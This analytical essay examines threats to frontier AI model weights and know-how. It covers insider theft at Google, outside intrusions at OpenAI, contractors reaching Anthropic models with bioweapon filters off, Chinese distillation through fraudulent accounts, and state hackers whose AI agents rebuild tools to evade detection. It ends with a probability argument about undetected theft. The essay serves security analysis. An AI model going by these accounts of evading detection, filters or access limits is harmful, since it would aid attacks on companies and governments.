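Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker apparently did not get training data, algorithms or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later and reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign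 government.

RAND has pointed out that some of the know-how for building models exists only in conversations. A staff forum is therefore a sensible place for a spy to look, and losing its contents can matter even if no model is stolen.

The case of Linwei Ding is much better documented because it went to trial. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup, then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer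 by copying and modifying Google's technology.

These files described a system for training models but did not include a trained model. They were more like the F-35 plans than like stolen weights, because a thief has to build or buy the hardware before getting much use from the files. They were closer to the code and methods that Ladish thought more dangerous to lose than weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors pointed out that he had cited China's national AI policies to investors. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, saying he wanted to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power.

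Judge Vince Chhabria found that insufficient and threw out the espionage convictions in August, but let the theft convictions stand, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding had faced up to ten years on each remaining count. He got one year minus a day, plus nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

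In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in startups. The law it used covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). That law does not require proof that a government was involved, so the sanctions don't contradict the judge.

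The ruling leaves open whether Chinese officials knew of the theft. It shows how hard a state link is to prove, even with the thief in court and his business plans in evidence. The case is also unflattering to Google. The company eventually detected the theft, but Ding stayed in his job for about seven months after his last upload, so it seems not to have noticed at the time, even though a judge considered him a feeble thief.

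Three researchers in India showed in 2026 that outsiders could also get into a leading AI company's internal systems. With help from Claude, the researchers, who work for a small security firm called Hacktron, reached an OpenAI employee's account and then an internal software repository in under 72 hours. They proposed a harmless change to the code as proof and avoided looking at anything sensitive. CBS News covered the break-in in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) after they disclosed it in September. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500, as Bradbury recounted in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026).

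The researchers held back, so outsiders can't tell how much a hostile intruder would have found. The break-in is weak evidence about the security of the weights, which a company can keep behind separate barriers. It is more worrying for source code, which many employees need to access. The three researchers, using a commercial AI model, were also far less capable than the attackers that RAND's top security levels are meant to stop. They had failed at one part of the work with Claude Opus 4.8, but got it working overnight after Anthropic released Opus 5.

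In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which it pays to rate and test its models, were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which drew on the company's August risk report.

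Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, had reported in April that a private group on the chat service Discord used Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One member was a contractor for Anthropic. The two accounts may describe the same incident, but that isn't established.

For a short time, these contractors had access to a very capable model without some of its safeguards, which is something a weight thief would want. Anthropic could shut them out, which it could not have done if they had been running their own copy.

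The same report disclosed a larger gap. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people working through Anthropic's human feedback platforms could use its models with those filters off. Anthropic thought someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. An AI model flagged some of the conversations as high risk. Anthropic's staff reviewed these, except for those by its own teams and most of the deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A spy who wants temporary use of a model may therefore need only a contractor's job, which is much easier to get than the weights.

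### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the main documented way Chinese companies have copied American models. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

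Saying that a government knows what its companies are doing is a weaker charge than saying it directs them, because it may know without having ordered the activity or received anything from it. The charge also concerns the models' answers, which the companies got by using the models as customers do, though often through middlemen that hid the companies' identities and locations.

The American companies had made similar accusations in February. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on Gemini. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that when Anthropic banned accounts, others took their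 place within hours. At the end of September OpenAI linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that the company offered no hard evidence.

The agencies' advisory contains some inconsistencies. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the general accusation, since three companies had separately reported the same kind of copying, but they make the advisory's finer details less reliable.

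Chinese officials replied in talks in July 2026 that distillation is a standard technique, according to a November report by Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*. They are right about the technique, and the American agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful. But the agencies object that the companies evaded regional restrictions and broke the terms of use to get access, which the officials' reply does not address.

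Another objection is that American companies trained their own models on text they scraped from the internet, often without permission. This weakens their moral complaint but doesn't affect whether the copying happened. The law is also unsettled. Whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets is a new question, according to Just Security.

The two sides also disagree about how much the copying helped. The American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development work. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the gain from any one campaign, which probably depends on what the company was trying to copy and how well it could use the data. The agencies' claim therefore goes further than the public evidence supports.

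A company that distils a model uses the model's answers to train its own, which it can keep improving and sell openly. It can collect more answers whenever the American company releases a better model. It still needs chips and skilled engineers, and it learns only from the answers it can get. It can't copy a model that nobody outside the developer can use, and filters may prevent it from copying some dangerous abilities.

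A thief with the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that no one thought to ask about. The developer may never have released that model. The thief can also remove the safeguards and generate as many answers as the available chips allow, with no supplier to notice or cut off access, so theft would make distillation easier too.

Distillation also calls for different defences from weight theft. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, or very roughly 4.5 gigabytes of text, while one terabyte of weights is more than 200 times as much. The text leaves the company as ordinary answers to customers, so a cap on outgoing data that is loose enough for customers will let a distiller through, even if it stops someone from copying out the weights. Anthropic could meet RAND's highest security level and still lose a good deal through distillation.

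The scale of the copying is weak evidence that these six companies did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A company with its own copy of Claude would have little reason to manage thousands of fake accounts. But the copying is almost no evidence about whether Chinese intelligence agencies have stolen a model, because they might have done so without sharing it.

### States that hack with AI

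State hackers now use AI for much of the work of breaking into systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one spying campaign, the operators used Claude, and their methods and targets matched those of Russian state hackers. Anthropic linked the campaign to a group known as Midnight Blizzard and counted more than 20 organisations among its targets, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

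The hackers stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. They wanted valuable technology from a private company, as a state stealing model weights would. AI agents did most of the routine work in the campaign, and people stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

When a security product detected the hackers' tools, the agents rebuilt them until it no longer did. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise a tool, because the attackers then had to make a new one. They lose much of that advantage if the replacement is automatic. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that left most of an attack to AI. By September 2026 it had found every kind of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, working in the same way.

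This also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Investigators used to treat an operation's sophistication as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic wrote that this is no longer reliable. Investigators might therefore discover a future theft of weights without being able to tell whether a government was behind it.

Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, so its report would not include state hackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches people who misuse its models. It found no hacking done with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

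On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using AI to breach several US government agencies. The hackers reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to US officials cited by the newspaper. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) names the tool as Artex, which can automate attacks and move quickly from one organisation to the next. Beijing routinely denies such accusations, and the FBI and White House had not responded to requests for comment.

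If the report is right, the hackers got past organisations with far more experience of foreign spies than any AI company has. Taking several terabytes of weights from a guarded server is a different task from reading an agency's files, so the report does not show that they could do it. But CrowdStrike, a security firm, had already said in June that China-linked hackers posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year, so such groups are unlikely to ignore AI companies.

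### What the lack of a known theft shows

None of these cases is a state theft of weights. How strongly this suggests that no such theft has happened depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Ladish called this general problem "security epistemology".

Suppose you start by thinking there is a 30% chance that some state has already stolen a frontier model's weights. Imagine 100 possible worlds, with a theft in 30 of them and none in the other 70. Suppose also that a theft has a 20% chance of becoming public. Of the 30 thefts, 6 come out and 24 stay hidden. You have heard of no theft, so you are in one of the 24 worlds with a hidden theft or the 70 with none:

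24 / (24 + 70) = 0.255, or about 26%.

Two years of silence would have lowered your estimate by only about four percentage points. Now suppose that a theft has a 90% chance of becoming public. Then 27 of the 30 come out and 3 stay hidden:

3 / (3 + 70) = 0.041, or about 4%.

In this second case, the lack of public reports is strong evidence against a theft. The calculation assumes that nobody reports a theft that didn't happen, and the 30% starting estimate is made up. A starting estimate of 60% would fall only to about 55% if thefts had a 20% chance of becoming public.

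State espionage is more like the 20% case. Unlike ransomware gangs, spies benefit from staying hidden, and copying a file leaves the original in place.

The victim of a breach may not notice it or may not disclose it. Anthropic learned about its contractors only through an outside tip, and OpenAI did not tell the public about the 2023 forum breach. After finding that its filters had been off for almost a year, Anthropic wrote that other undiscovered problems of this kind now seemed more likely. The cases that became public also had unusual features that helped expose them. For example, Ding was careless, and Hacktron wanted people to know.

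There are reasons to think the true figure is above 20%. Moving terabytes of data is harder to hide than reading email, and the breaches at SolarWinds and the US personnel office eventually came out. But nobody knows how many similar operations never did, so we can't estimate the rate from these examples. Discovery can take more than a year, as it did at SolarWinds, so the absence of news is stronger evidence against a theft in 2024 than against one last month. Stricter reporting rules would strengthen that evidence, but only for thefts that companies notice.
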